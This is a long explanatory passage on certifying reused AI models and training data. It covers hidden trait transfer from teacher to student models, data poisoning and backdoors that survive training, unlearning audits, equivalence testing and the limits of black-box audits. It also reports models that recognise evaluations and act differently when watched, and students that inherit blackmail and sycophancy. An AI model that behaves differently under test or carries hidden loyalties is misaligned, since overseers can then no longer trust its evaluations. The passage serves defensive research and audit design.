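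After every example about dates is removed, the student still has more than 9,000 answers from the same teacher. The team suggests that these may contain milder forms of the behaviour, or that the student may infer from them what sort of assistant it should be and answer questions about dates the way that assistant would. Replacement answers show the student how to behave on those questions, so it doesn't have to infer this.

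Google DeepMind's researchers don't think this is subliminal learning, mainly because the teacher and student had different starting weights. The strength of the behaviours also didn't simply track the teacher's. Students showed less date confusion than their teachers but more blackmail. A third trait, expressing distress when a user repeatedly says the model is wrong, depended more on which prompts were used than on the teacher. The team still doesn't know which features of the remaining answers carry the behaviours. For a buyer, this is in one respect worse than the owl result, because choosing a student with a different base model gives no protection.

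### Looking for a hidden trait

Cloud and colleagues searched their own data for signs of the owl preference. Language models could not reliably classify the number sequences, with or without labelled examples, and the researchers found nothing when they read many of the sequences themselves. Data deliberately poisoned to pass on a trait can be just as hard to filter out. *Phantom Transfer* (2026) reports that such data lost only a little of its effect under every data-level defence tested.

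A signal that is invisible in each record may still show up in the average. *Towards Identifying the Dataset Biases Causing Phantom Transfer* (Jürß and Liò, 2026) calculates an embedding for every answer in a suspect dataset and subtracts the embedding of a clean model's answer to the same prompt. It then averages the differences over the dataset and lists the 20 words from a large vocabulary that are closest to that average. For data that GPT-4.1 wrote with a hidden bias towards the United Kingdom, one version of the method returned words such as "telly", "bloke" and "chap".

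They scored the method with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect identification and 0 for guessing. When they knew which model had written the data and could use a clean copy of that model for comparison, the method scored 0.83, finding 97 per cent of the biases with a false alarm rate of 7 per cent. When they had to use other models for comparison, it scored 0.46, finding 57 per cent with a false alarm rate of 11 per cent, because differences in the models' ordinary writing styles obscured the bias. If those rates held in general and 10 datasets in 1,000 had a bias on some topic, an inspector who didn't know which models had written the data would miss about four of the biased datasets and wrongly flag about 109 others.

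Real datasets may well be harder to inspect, because every example in the test datasets came from a biased teacher and each dataset had only one bias. The method also can't distinguish data that favour a topic from data that oppose it. Still, the results are the clearest evidence that knowing the teacher improves inspection.

Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Defence Against the Dark Arts of Distillation*, search for a teacher model's traits without a list of candidates. They fine-tune the same base model separately on several datasets, each generated by the same teacher for a different task, and record how the weights change. Most of the changes vary between datasets because the tasks teach different skills, but a trait of the teacher should appear in the weight changes from every dataset to about the same degree. They therefore look for directions in which the average change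 is large compared with its variance across datasets.

Suppose three datasets move the model by 1.0, 1.1 and 0.9 in an "owl" direction and by 6, 1.5 and 1.5 in a "coding" direction. The average is 3 for coding and 1 for owls, but the variance is 4.5 for coding and less than 0.01 for owls. Dividing each average by its variance gives about 0.7 for coding and 150 for owls, so the owl direction stands out even though nobody was looking for it.

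Egan and colleagues exaggerate the direction and talk to the resulting model to find out what the direction means. Models with a hidden favourite animal began mentioning it in answers to unrelated questions, such as one about the capital of France. Removing the right amount of the direction eliminated the preference with little loss of skill. The method returns a direction whether or not there is a trait, and they describe it as a screening procedure. They tested it on one 7-billion-weight model with rank-8 adapters, and did not test it on traits that appear only after a trigger. It also requires several datasets that are known to share a teacher, so an inspector needs good records to use it.

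No single check is likely to find every kind of trait. In the digit-recognising network, Madl could predict before training how much a student would inherit by comparing its first update with the teacher's shift. The same check was unreliable in pretrained language models, where a preference for a particular name passed to the student even when Madl excluded that name from training, because related words carried it. A scan of the finished student could still detect this preference, since the name had become far more probable. But sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with whatever the user says, passed to students at about 63 per cent of its strength in the teacher, and none of the four audits Madl tried detected it. For traits like that, Madl recommends controlling how the data and the student are made.

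### What to record about generated data

A certificate for generated data therefore has to identify the teacher, and the name of a model is not enough. The teacher that loved owls had exactly the same weights as the student before training. A hash of those weights would match that of the unmodified model, because the only difference was an instruction in the system prompt. The record needs to describe the teacher in the condition in which it wrote the data:

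- a hash of its weights and of any adapter in use, with the base model it came from
- the full system prompt, the prompts it answered and the settings for choosing its words
- whether the student will train on the teacher's text or on its probabilities
- what the filter removed, how much, and which model wrote any replacements
- how the teacher behaved in tests under that same system prompt.

The share of plans that a filter removes is worth recording because it is evidence about the teacher. If the filter rejects 84 per cent of one teacher's plans and almost none of another's, the first teacher probably has a problem that the surviving plans won't show.

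The seller also has to state in the certificate which student models it covers. Training on the same file of numbers could change which animal one model names as its favourite and have no effect on another, depending on the base model, the adapter's rank and the system prompt. A seller who has tested the data on a single base model can report the result for that model, training method and amount of data, and the buyer can then see whether it applies to their own plans.

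Even a complete record doesn't show that the teacher was free of unwanted traits. The teacher's maker may have trained it on an older model's answers, which could have passed on traits nobody has thought to test for. But with the record, a buyer knows where to look if somebody later finds a fault in the teacher.

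## What happens to a contaminant when material is mixed, retrained or unlearned?

A certificate describes a dataset or model as it was when tested, but buyers usually change it afterwards. They mix a dataset with others, fine-tune a model on their own data, or compress it to run on cheaper machines. If they discover a contaminant, they may try to remove it without training a new model. Any of these changes can make an accurate certificate out of date.

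### Clean data can strengthen poisoned data

Adding clean data does not always weaken poisoned data. In pretraining, about 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor, no matter how much clean text surrounded them. Bowers, Ali and colleagues (2026) report the same pattern in *Poisoning Fine-tuning Datasets of Constitutional Classifiers*, which fine-tunes a classifier that screens a chatbot's conversations for harmful content.

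Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, found that adding clean data can make poisoned data more effective. They adapted the owl experiment by telling Alibaba's Qwen3-8B to answer only in German and keeping 5,000 filtered number sequences it wrote for a user called Michael. A student trained on these sequences never answered in German. The team then added 100,000 sequences the ordinary model had written for users with other names or no name. A student trained on the mixture answered in German 72 per cent of the time when a prompt mentioned Michael, and never when it didn't. Longer training on the poisoned sequences alone did not have this effect.

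They found a similar pattern with a more worrying trait, misaligned answers to unrelated questions. The poisoned examples were answers that exploited how a task was graded, each under a system prompt that asked the model only to pass the grading script. After training on these alone, Qwen3-8B gave misaligned answers 6.7 per cent of the time under that prompt, up from 4.3 per cent before training. When the team replaced 80 per cent of the examples with the model's own ordinary answers to similar tasks, the rate rose to 15.7 per cent. Under a normal prompt, the rate stayed close to the untrained model's. Both datasets had 970 examples, so the amount of data can't explain the difference.

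Clarke and colleagues explain the effect with a simple regression model that predicts the trait by adding a score for the task to a score for the name.

| Input | Number task | Name "Michael" | German trait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned example | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Clean example | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Later chat question from Michael | 0 | 1 | ? |

With only poisoned examples, the scores for the number task and the name must add up to 1, but any split fits the data. Training favours the smallest change to the model that fits. The task makes up most of each example, so linking the trait to the task takes less change than linking it to a single name, and the task gets nearly all of the score. A chat question doesn't involve the task, so the student answers in English. Clean examples contain the task without the trait, so they force the task's score down to 0 and leave the name with a score of 1.

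In the full model, the share of the teacher's trait that a student shows in reply to Michael's chat question is

L = 1 / (1 + c/nₚ + c/(a + q·n꜀))

Here nₚ and n꜀ are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and q measures how closely the clean task resembles the poisoned one, from 0 to 1. The constants a and c represent how strongly training resists linking the trait to the task and to the name, respectively. If a is 50 and c is 1,500, L is about 3 per cent with 5,000 poisoned examples alone. Adding 100,000 clean examples of the same task raises it to 76 per cent, while adding unrelated data (q = 0) leaves it at 3 per cent. The team chose these constants for illustration, so the closeness of 76 per cent to the measured 72 per cent is weak evidence for the model. The equation also does not explain why 50,000 poisoned examples were enough to teach Google's Gemma the trait with no clean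 data.

The kind of clean data matters. When general instruction data replaced all the clean number sequences, the model gave no German answers. In the misalignment experiment, though, a common instruction dataset still raised the rate to 9.7 per cent, so a buyer can't assume that only near-identical data are risky.

Suppose one company sells the 5,000 poisoned sequences and another sells the 100,000 clean ones. A certifier who trains a trial model on either dataset alone will find no German and can truthfully report that. A buyer who trains on both gets the backdoor. A certifier who tests the mixture will notice the problem only if a test question includes Michael's name. These experiments show that datasets that pass separately can produce a backdoor when mixed. However, they used small models, mostly with adapters, and the team constructed the poisoned data itself, so nobody knows how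 often such combinations arise in practice. Clarke and colleagues suggest removing features that identify a source, such as a distinctive template, before mixing datasets, but have not tested this.

### Further training often leaves a backdoor in place

Compressing or fine-tuning a model can bring out behaviour that didn't appear in tests of the original. Even harmless fine-tuning examples can weaken a model's safety training, as Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) found in *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*. A certificate for a set of weights therefore doesn't automatically cover a compressed or fine-tuned copy.

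A backdoor can survive further training on clean data. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) cites experiments on early OLMo models in which backdoors from pretraining often survived later training, including one that took up only 0.001 per cent of the pretraining data. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) poisoned 0.1 per cent of the pretraining data for models that operate a computer, then trained the models on clean data in three further stages. They counted an attack as successful if the model gave the harmful command at least once in 32 attempts when the trigger was present. For the largest model, with 4 billion weights, the success rate was 92.0 per cent after the first clean stage, 91.3 per cent after the second and 92.7 per cent after the third.

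The final rate was 51.9 per cent for a model with 1.7 billion weights and 13.1 per cent for one with 600 million. With a different kind of trigger, even the largest model reached only 10.5 per cent. General benchmarks did not reveal the poisoning, since the poisoned 4-billion-weight models averaged 58.5 per cent and the clean one 58.3. The attack also rarely worked on the base models before fine-tuning, so a certifier who tested only the base model would probably have passed it.

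*Lethe* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared nine methods for deliberately removing backdoors, including the researchers' own. One test used Meta's Llama 2 and five backdoors that made it misjudge whether a film review was positive. Ordinary fine-tuning on clean reviews cut the success rate of four backdoors to between 0 and 5.2 per cent, but left the fifth, which needed several trigger words to appear together, at 100 per cent. A buyer who doesn't know what kind of backdoor a model has can't tell which of these results to expect.

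Their own method trains a second model on a small amount of clean data and merges its weights with those of the suspect model. It also adds dictionary definitions of important words to each prompt, to draw the model's attention away from a trigger. Together, these steps cut the success rate of every backdoor in the main classification tests to below 7 per cent, though one chat backdoor still worked 16 per cent of the time. A certificate based on these results would have to make the added definitions a condition of use, because the merged weights alone give only part of the protection. Several of the backdoors had been planted by editing weights directly, which Li and colleagues found less effective on newer models. Removing them may therefore be a poor guide to how well a method handles more durable backdoors.

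Fine-tuning on clean data can leave a backdoor working, or remove it by ruining the model. In *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (2026), it left five of six backdoors in an image-captioning model working more than 83 per cent of the time. In another model, it cut a backdoor's success rate to 0.2 per cent, but the model's score on ordinary questions about images fell from 83.56 to 8.66.

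*Backdoor Collapse* (2025) weakens unknown backdoors by planting new ones and training the model to ignore the new triggers. This also weakened the original backdoors because the two sets ended up close together in the model's internal activity. The average success rate fell to 4.41 per cent. But when *Backdoor in the Loop* (2026) tried a related method on a model that finds documents for a search agent, it removed the added backdoor completely and left the original in place. Removing a known backdoor is therefore unreliable evidence that an unknown one has gone.

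A low average success rate can also understate the risk from repeated attempts. If each attempt had an independent 4.41 per cent chance of success, an attacker who made 32 attempts would succeed at least once about 76 per cent of the time.

### What unlearning can guarantee

Sometimes a developer knows exactly which records it should not have used, for instance because their owner complained. Exact unlearning produces a model with the same statistical distribution as one retrained from scratch without those records. The definition refers to a distribution because training involves random choices, so two runs on the same data rarely give identical weights. Retraining from scratch meets this definition but costs as much as training a new model. A developer can reduce the cost by dividing the data among many separate models and retraining only those that used the records, but each model then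 learns from less data.

Certified removal asks for something close to this. For any set S of possible models, such as all those that fail a particular test, it requires that

P(unlearned model is in S) ≤ e^ε × P(retrained model is in S) + δ

and that the same holds with the two models swapped. Smaller values of ε (epsilon) and δ (delta) give a stronger guarantee. Suppose δ is 0 and 1 per cent of retrained models would fail the test. If ε is 0.1, at most about 1.1 per cent of unlearned models can fail it. If ε is 5, the guarantee allows more than 99 per cent of them to fail, so a certificate that gives no value for ε tells a buyer very little.

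The mathematics works best for simple models. Guo and colleagues proved a guarantee for linear models in 2020, using a method that *A Robust Certified Machine Unlearning Method Under Distribution Shift* (2026) summarises. The method estimates where retraining would have ended from the slope and curvature of the error at the current weights. If the earlier one-weight model, whose error is half the squared difference, is trained on the numbers 1, 5 and 12, its best weight is their average, 6. To remove the 12, the developer calculates the slope of the average error on the remaining numbers, which is 6 − 3 = 3, and divides it by the curvature, which is 1. Subtracting the result from 6 gives 3, exactly where retraining on 1 and 5 would end. For other simple models, the result is close to where retraining would end, and random noise can hide the remaining difference.

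This works because the error is convex, meaning its graph has a single valley. A neural network's error has many valleys, so a step based on the local slope may end far from where retraining would. Most proofs therefore don't apply to neural networks. *Certified Unlearning for Neural Networks* (2025) does not assume convexity. Its method limits the size of the weights and adds noise until little of the removed records' influence can remain, then trains on the permitted data to recover lost performance. Too much noise would erase so much of what the model learned that the developer might as well retrain from scratch.

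Even a perfect guarantee covers only the records on the developer's list. If another page in the training data contains the same passage, a model retrained without the listed copy may still learn it. The guarantee also doesn't cover a backdoor whose poisoned records nobody has found.

### What audits of unlearned models found

In July 2026, Sarmasarkar, Koloskova and Koyejo published *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms*, which presents a test for claims of certified removal. They repeatedly trained a model on randomly chosen batches of data, applied the unlearning method, and tried to guess from the resulting model which batches it had been trained on. If unlearning works, they should do little better than chance. The more often they guess correctly, the larger ε must be.

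On a small image classifier, two methods with proofs for neural networks passed. Common methods without a guarantee did badly. Further training on the permitted data, for example, implied an ε of more than 80. The worst result, 142.5, came from a method proved only for simpler models whose error is convex, so its certificate was worthless for this classifier.

Passing the audit is weaker evidence than failing it. For one of the proven methods, the audit measured an ε of about 0 even when the auditors set the target to 100,000, a value at which the guarantee is practically meaningless. The audit can expose a false guarantee, but it may not reveal that a true one is very weak. Koloskova and Koyejo had also helped develop that method, so an independent repeat of the audit would be useful.

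For large language models, developers mostly rely on unlearning methods with no guarantee and check that the model no longer gives the forbidden answers. In *Measure, Don't Optimize*, Song, Liu and colleagues (2026) examined 398 models produced by eight such methods. Each model was supposed to have forgotten facts about invented authors. The team asked questions that referred to an author indirectly and, when the model didn't name the author, used a technique that translates its internal activity into words to check for the name. On a scale where 0 is the score of a model never trained on those authors and 1 is that of the original model, the median was 0.69. Of the 398 models, 85 per cent retained more access to the names than the model never trained on them.

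To check whether this mattered, the team fine-tuned some of the models on facts about a few of the forgotten authors and then asked about the others. Models with higher scores tended to recover the forgotten facts in fewer training steps (a correlation of −0.70). *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition* (2026) also found that models with more leftover knowledge were easier to attack. But Song and colleagues' score could not predict which facts would return, so it can't certify that a model has forgotten a particular record. Among models that had passed the usual test of forgetting, the score was only weakly related to how much they recovered.

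The score also became unreliable when developers trained models to lower it. Song and colleagues added a penalty for high scores to the unlearning process, which lowered the score from 0.67 to 0.55. But the share of forgotten facts that later fine-tuning revived rose from 28.3 to 38.7 per cent, because the penalty had made the remaining knowledge harder for the test to detect. A certifier who publishes a test like this should expect some suppliers to train their models to pass it. With some settings, though, two of the unlearning methods left almost nothing for fine-tuning to revive.

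Song and colleagues could compare each model with one that had never seen the invented authors. A real developer usually has no such model, because the reason for unlearning is to avoid training one. Xu and Strohmer (2025), in *Machine Unlearning via Information Theoretic Regularization*, point out that approximate removal is hard to certify without it. Even retraining doesn't fully prove removal to an outsider, since a developer could forge the log of the new run.

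### Training a fresh model on the old one's answers

*Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee, Foote and colleagues, 2025) shows why checking a model's answers is not enough to confirm unlearning. The researchers trained one small model on English and Korean text and another on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to imitate the English-only one until their outputs were almost identical. When they trained both models on Korean text, the formerly bilingual one learned the language much faster. A model that started from random weights and imitated the same English-only outputs learned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model.

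A practical way to make removal last may be to suppress the unwanted ability with an ordinary unlearning method, then train a fresh model to imitate the result. The fresh model copies the old model's behavior without access to whatever remains hidden in the old weights. In some tests, it resisted relearning the ability almost as well as a model trained only on filtered data.

Starting from random weights is expensive, so Lee and colleagues also tried damaging the old weights and repairing them by distillation. They shrink the weights and add noise:

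new starting weights = (1 − α) × unlearned weights + αβ × random noise

The developer chooses α between 0 and 1, and β sets the size of the noise. A larger α erases more of what the old model knew but requires more training to repair the model. At the strongest setting, the method matched the robustness of retraining on perfectly filtered data, using 60 to 80 per cent as much computation. It also needed labels for only 0.01 per cent of the pretraining data, whereas filtering would have required labels for all of it.

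The main experiments used models of about 100 million weights and broad abilities such as Korean or multiplication. They didn't test whether distillation removes a single copyrighted passage or an unknown backdoor. A student model can also still acquire other traits from its teacher's outputs. A certificate for the distilled model would need to specify which ability the developer had suppressed and how much retraining the model had resisted.

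### Letting many models vote

A developer can also limit the effect of poisoned records before anyone finds them. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (2020) introduced a way to do this for classifiers. A hash of each record assigns it to one of many separate groups. The developer trains one model on each group, and the models vote on every answer. Since each record belongs to only one group, adding a poisoned record can change at most one vote.

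Suppose 250 models judge an image, and 160 vote "cat" while 90 vote "dog". If one poisoned record makes a model switch from cat to dog, the lead shrinks by two, from 70 to 68. After 34 switches the vote is still 126 to 124 for cat, so 34 added records cannot change the answer, whatever they contain. A 35th could tie the vote. Altering an existing record may count as two changes, because its new hash can move it to a different group and so affect two models.

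This guarantee holds even if no one identifies the poisoned records or the trigger. It also holds if poisoned and clean data interact in the way Clarke and colleagues describe, because it assumes nothing about how a model learns from its group. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) notes that it covers backdoors too, provided the trigger would have no effect on models trained without the poison. But the guarantee applies to each answer separately, and an answer chosen by a narrow vote gets little protection. The original method could guarantee at least half of its test answers against more than 500 added images for handwritten digits, but against only nine for a harder set of small colour photographs.

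Developers don't pretrain large language models this way because the models would be worse and take more computation to run. If the Olmo team had divided its 5.9 trillion tokens among 250 models, each would have learned from fewer than 24 billion, and every answer would require running all 250. Voting is also awkward for free text, since two models can give the same answer in different words. The models could vote on each token instead, but a long answer contains hundreds of tokens, and a narrow vote on any one could change what follows.

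Even a unanimous vote of 250 models would be guaranteed safe only up to about 125 poisoned records, half the 250 documents that planted a backdoor in Anthropic's experiments. The protection might be much better in practice, because 250 poisoned documents spread over 250 groups would leave each model with about one.

*Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) tested voting on a smaller scale, in fine-tuning. It divided a fine-tuning dataset among 20 copies of OLMo-1B, a model with a billion weights, and had the copies vote on each token. In one test, where an attacker had manipulated 10 per cent of the data, the attack's success rate fell from 35.7 per cent for a single model to 1.49 per cent for the group. But all 20 copies came from the same base model, so any backdoor already in it could control every vote.

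## If two models give the same answers, are they equally clean?

A buyer who can't trace a model's full history may settle for comparing it with a model they already trust. If the two give the same answers, the match shows at best that the reused model is as clean as the reference. If both trained on the answers to a test, they may match perfectly and both be contaminated. A match also doesn't help a buyer who cares about permission, which depends on the model's history. The comparison is more promising for backdoors and inherited traits, because these are faults in how a model behaves.

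### Comparing two sets of answers

Two copies of the same model rarely write identical text, because a language model normally picks each token at random according to its probabilities. A tester must therefore compare the range of answers each model gives. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) describes a way for paying customers of companies that host Meta's Llama models to do this. Such a company can save money by quantizing the weights, and its customers may never find out because they see only the answers.

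The tester puts the same prompts to the service and to a trusted copy of the model, and collects several answers to each prompt from both. The null hypothesis is that both sets of answers come from the same distribution. To measure the distance between the sets, the tester needs a kernel, which is a rule for scoring how alike two answers are. Gao and colleagues' preferred kernel counts the positions at which two answers have the same token. The distance, called the maximum mean discrepancy, is

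MMD = (average score within the reference's answers) + (average score within the service's answers) − 2 × (average score between the two)

If two models are the same, an answer from one is as similar to the other model's answers as it is to other answers from its own model, and the distance between the models is close to zero.

Suppose the only prompt asks for a French city in one word. The reference answers "Paris" 90 per cent of the time and "Lyon" 10 per cent, while the service answers "Paris" 70 per cent of the time and "Lyon" 30 per cent. Two answers from the reference match 82 per cent of the time, two from the service match 58 per cent, and one from each match 66 per cent. The distance is 0.82 + 0.58 − 2 × 0.66 = 0.08. Small samples from identical models would also differ a little by chance, so the tester shuffles the answers between the two sets many times and recalculates the distance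 each time. If the original distance is larger than 95 per cent of the shuffled distances, the tester rejects the null hypothesis.

Using 250 answers from each model, an average of 10 for each of 25 prompts, the test had a median power of 77.4 per cent against quantized and watermarked versions of five models. It was much weaker at detecting a switch from full-precision to 16-bit weights. It detected fine-tuning on 1,000 examples more than half the time, even when the examples were computer code and the test prompts asked for continuations of Wikipedia paragraphs.

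In summer 2024, the team audited 31 services run by nine companies, for less than a dollar per audit, and flagged 11 of the services. Perplexity's version of Llama 3 8B differed from Meta's published weights about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo, another company's model, did. Liang co-founded Together AI, whose services passed every test. The paper discloses this and says Together did not see the results before publication.

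A pass is harder to interpret than a flag because this kernel compares one position at a time and can miss differences in how tokens combine. Suppose one model answers "yes yes" or "no no" and another answers "yes no" or "no yes", each with equal probability. Both models give "yes" half the time at each position, so the distance between them is zero, even though they never give the same answer.

Honest companies also run the same model at different temperatures (a setting for how random the answers are) and with their own system prompts. A tester who treats every such difference as fraud will accuse honest companies, but a test that allows for these differences is less likely to detect real fraud. *API-TAIL* (2026) considers a company that secretly answers a tenth of requests with a cheaper model. The paper adapts Gao and colleagues' test to tolerate honest variation, and finds that the adapted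 test has no power to detect this substitution in 200 requests.

The paper's own method first adjusts for the temperature that best fits the whole batch, then counts individual answers that would still be very unlikely to come from the advertised model. It caught the substitution at least 69 per cent of the time in 13 of 16 settings, and its false alarm rate was at most 6.9 per cent for each of the 26 honest services. In one setting, though, the substitute was the previous version of the advertised model, and the method had no power to detect it even with 400 requests. This is discouraging for a buyer whose reused model is closely related to the reference.

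### Checking that a company runs the model it names

A tester can remove most of the randomness if the company reveals the random seed it used. Some variation remains, because computers round numbers differently depending on the chip and on how many requests they are handling. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which a Qwen model gave 80 different answers when run 1,000 times on the same prompt with random choice switched off.

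DiFR tolerates this rounding. The tester feeds the company's answer into a trusted copy of the model and works out, at each position, which token the copy would have picked with the same seed. The copy gives every possible token a total made up of the model's own score and a random number, which the temperature scales up or down, and picks the token with the highest total. Over 98 per cent of the company's tokens normally match the copy's choices. For the rest, the tester calculates

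gap = (total for the copy's token) − (total for the company's token)

If the copy gives "cat" a total of 5.02 and the company's token, "dog", a total of 5.00, rounding could easily explain the difference. A gap of 3 would suggest something else is wrong. The tester averages the gaps over many tokens and compares that average with those from honest runs on several kinds of hardware. With 300 tokens, the method separated 4-bit quantized models from genuine ones almost perfectly. For one model, it was less reliable at detecting a small change in temperature, because honest runs on different chips varied almost as much.

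If a model's tokens match those of a trusted copy, that is strong evidence that the company runs the weights it names. The comparison would also expose many accidental faults. But if those weights contain a backdoor, the trusted copy contains it too, and every token can still match. A buyer who downloads the weights can verify them more simply by comparing hashes. Neither method shows whether a fine-tuned or compressed model still behaves like the reference, since its weights are supposed to differ.

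### Setting a margin

Failing to find a difference between two models doesn't prove that they are equivalent, because the test may have been too small to find one. To claim equivalence, a seller has to state a margin, which is the largest difference that would still count as "the same". *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) examined 16 published claims that a compressed model performs as well as the original, and found that none had stated a numerical margin in advance.

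*How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026), a guide for engineers and computer scientists, gives a simple procedure. The tester fixes the margin before seeing any data, calculates a 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference between the models, and claims equivalence only if the whole interval lies inside the margin. With a margin of 2 percentage points, an interval from −1.1 to +1.4 supports the claim, but one from −0.5 to +2.6 extends past the margin, even though it includes zero and an ordinary test would report no significant difference. Fixing the margin first prevents the seller from seeing the second interval and then choosing a margin of 3 points to claim equivalence.

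A buyer worried about a contaminant often needs the tester to check only that the reused model is not worse than the reference by more than the margin, which statisticians call non-inferiority. If the reused model gives harmful answers less often than the reference, the buyer has no reason to reject it.

Narrow margins are expensive. For two models that take the same exam, Singh calculates the number of questions needed as

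n = ((1.645 + 0.842) × √d / m)²

Here m is the margin and d is the share of questions that one model gets right and the other gets wrong. With the two numbers in the formula, the test has at most a 5 per cent chance of wrongly certifying a difference as large as the margin, and an 80 per cent chance of passing two equally accurate models. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, a compressed model and its original typically disagree in this way on 14 per cent of questions. A margin of 2 points then requires 2,164 questions, and a margin of 1 point requires 8,656. A margin of 0.1 points, which might still be too wide to detect a dangerous fault, would require about 866,000.

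Models with equal scores can also behave differently. Singh compared two compressed versions of one model on 1,000 maths problems, averaging over five runs. Their scores differed by only 0.58 points, but the first was right and the second wrong on 9.1 per cent of the problems, and the reverse was true on 8.5 per cent.

Singh also collected 1,707 comparisons of two models from public records. In 145 of them the models had identical scores, but in 128 of those 145 they got different questions right. Similarly, two models might each give harmful answers to 1 per cent of requests, but to different requests. A company that had learned to block the requests that the reference model answers harmfully would then have little protection against the reused model's harmful answers.

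### What 3,000 clean answers show

When testing for a serious fault, the buyer usually hopes to see no failures. If n random prompts produce none, the tester can say with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n, a result known as the rule of three. For 3,000 prompts, the limit is about 0.1 per cent. The same arithmetic applies to reading a random sample of documents.

Srivastava (2026) gives a general formula in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*. A tester needs at least ln(1/η)/ε prompts to have a probability of 1 − η of seeing a behaviour that occurs on a share ε of prompts. For a behaviour that occurs on one prompt in 1,000, that is about 3,000 prompts for 95 per cent confidence and 4,600 for 99 per cent.

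A limit of 0.1 per cent may not be reassuring, because a service that handles a million requests a day could fail up to 1,000 times a day without exceeding it. The limit also assumes that the tester notices every failure.

More importantly, the limit applies only to prompts of the kind the tester used. Srivastava gives the example of a self-driving car tested on data with very little snow, whose owner lives in a snowy region and meets snow on nearly every trip. A different system prompt can create the same gap between testing and use, as it did with the student model that mentioned wolves mainly under Qwen's default prompt.

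### Looking for a trigger by chance

With a backdoor, the attacker decides which prompts cause the failure and can choose ones that no tester is likely to try. Suppose a model has a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and the trigger is a particular string of three tokens. There are 50,000³, or 1.25 × 10¹⁴, possible three-token strings, so a tester who tries a million of them at random has about an 8 in a billion chance of hitting the trigger. Longer prompts help, because a random prompt of 1,000 tokens contains 998 overlapping three-token strings, but a million such prompts would still have only about an 8 in a million chance of including the trigger.

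An attacker might choose an ordinary phrase as the trigger, which would be easier to guess than a random string. But if the inputs that trigger the behaviour are scattered unpredictably, Srivastava proves that it doesn't help a tester to choose each question based on the previous answers. If those inputs make up a share ε of all inputs, the chance that m questions include one is at most mε. For a share of one in a million, the chance with 10,000 questions is at most 1 per cent.

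In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) trained models that were almost indistinguishable from their parent models on ordinary prompts but had a harmful hidden behaviour under narrow conditions. Black-box audits missed this behaviour unless the auditors already knew whom it favoured.

### A proof that testing can fail

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves a much stronger result. Its example is a bank that pays an outside company to train a classifier that approves or rejects loans. The bank can easily check the classifier's accuracy on past applications. But a dishonest company could plant a backdoor and then charge applicants to tell them which small changes to their application will guarantee approval.

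The theorem is that a dishonest trainer can add a backdoor to any classifier so that no efficient tester who can only submit inputs and see the answers can tell the backdoored version from the original. Even with this access to both versions, the tester cannot feasibly find a single input on which they differ. "Efficient" means roughly that the tester's work does not grow explosively as the problem gets larger. Trying every possible input would eventually reveal a difference, but would take too long for inputs of realistic size.

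The proof assumes that secure digital signatures exist, meaning that nobody can forge a signature in a feasible amount of time without the private key. Most cryptographers accept this assumption. The signatures that protect model files also rely on it, so a buyer who rejected the proof on these grounds would have to stop trusting signed weights too.

The result means that equivalence testing cannot detect this kind of backdoor, even when the tester has the clean reference and can query both models on any input. The two models match on every input the tester can feasibly find, so the suspect model would pass even with the narrowest equivalence margin. Goldwasser and colleagues also show that this kind of backdoor can survive further training by the buyer.

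The theorem describes what a skilled attacker could do, not how often anyone does it. It applies to classifiers and assumes that the attacker controls the finished model. An attacker who can only add poisoned documents to someone else's training data has far less control, so the theorem doesn't show that the backdoors planted with 250 documents are undetectable in this sense. Some backdoors in the paper stay hidden even from a tester who can read the weights, but the proofs for those cover only certain simple kinds of model.

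Goldwasser and colleagues also consider defences that don't depend on finding the backdoor. One adds random noise to every input, which can disrupt the small changes that activate the backdoor. This works only if the user knows roughly how large those changes are, and an attacker who expects the noise can design the backdoor to withstand it.

### Models that recognise tests

A model may also behave differently in a test without anyone having planted a backdoor. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that in AISI's tests a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96 per cent of cases. 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控* (2026), a Chinese news report on the work, adds that Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluator was reading its chain of thought.

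A model that suspects it is being tested won't necessarily behave differently. But suppose it has a fault that appears only when it doesn't suspect a test. If 3,000 test runs produce no failures and the model suspects a test in 96 per cent of them, only 120 runs could have revealed the fault. By the rule of three, the fault could still occur in up to about 2.5 per cent of runs where the model doesn't suspect a test. The limit would be 0.1 per cent if all 3,000 runs could have revealed it.

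There is some evidence that models behave differently when they suspect they are being tested. The blogger peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, gave two Anthropic models a task with a tempting shortcut, with and without an opening line saying the task was part of a benchmark.

| Model | Took the shortcut, no added line | Took the shortcut, with the line |
|---|---|---|
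| Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% |
| Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% |

The line doubled the measured difference between the two models, from 23 to 46 percentage points, so a tester comparing them would find a very different gap depending on how obvious the test was. The experiment used a single task, and peralice calls the results very tentative.

The effect can also go the other way. OpenAI researchers tested whether six models respect warnings and compared the results with the same models' behaviour in similar situations in real use. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reported that the models did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. Their written reasoning mentioned a test in 57 to 84 per cent of the test cases, compared with 5 to 24 per cent of the real ones.

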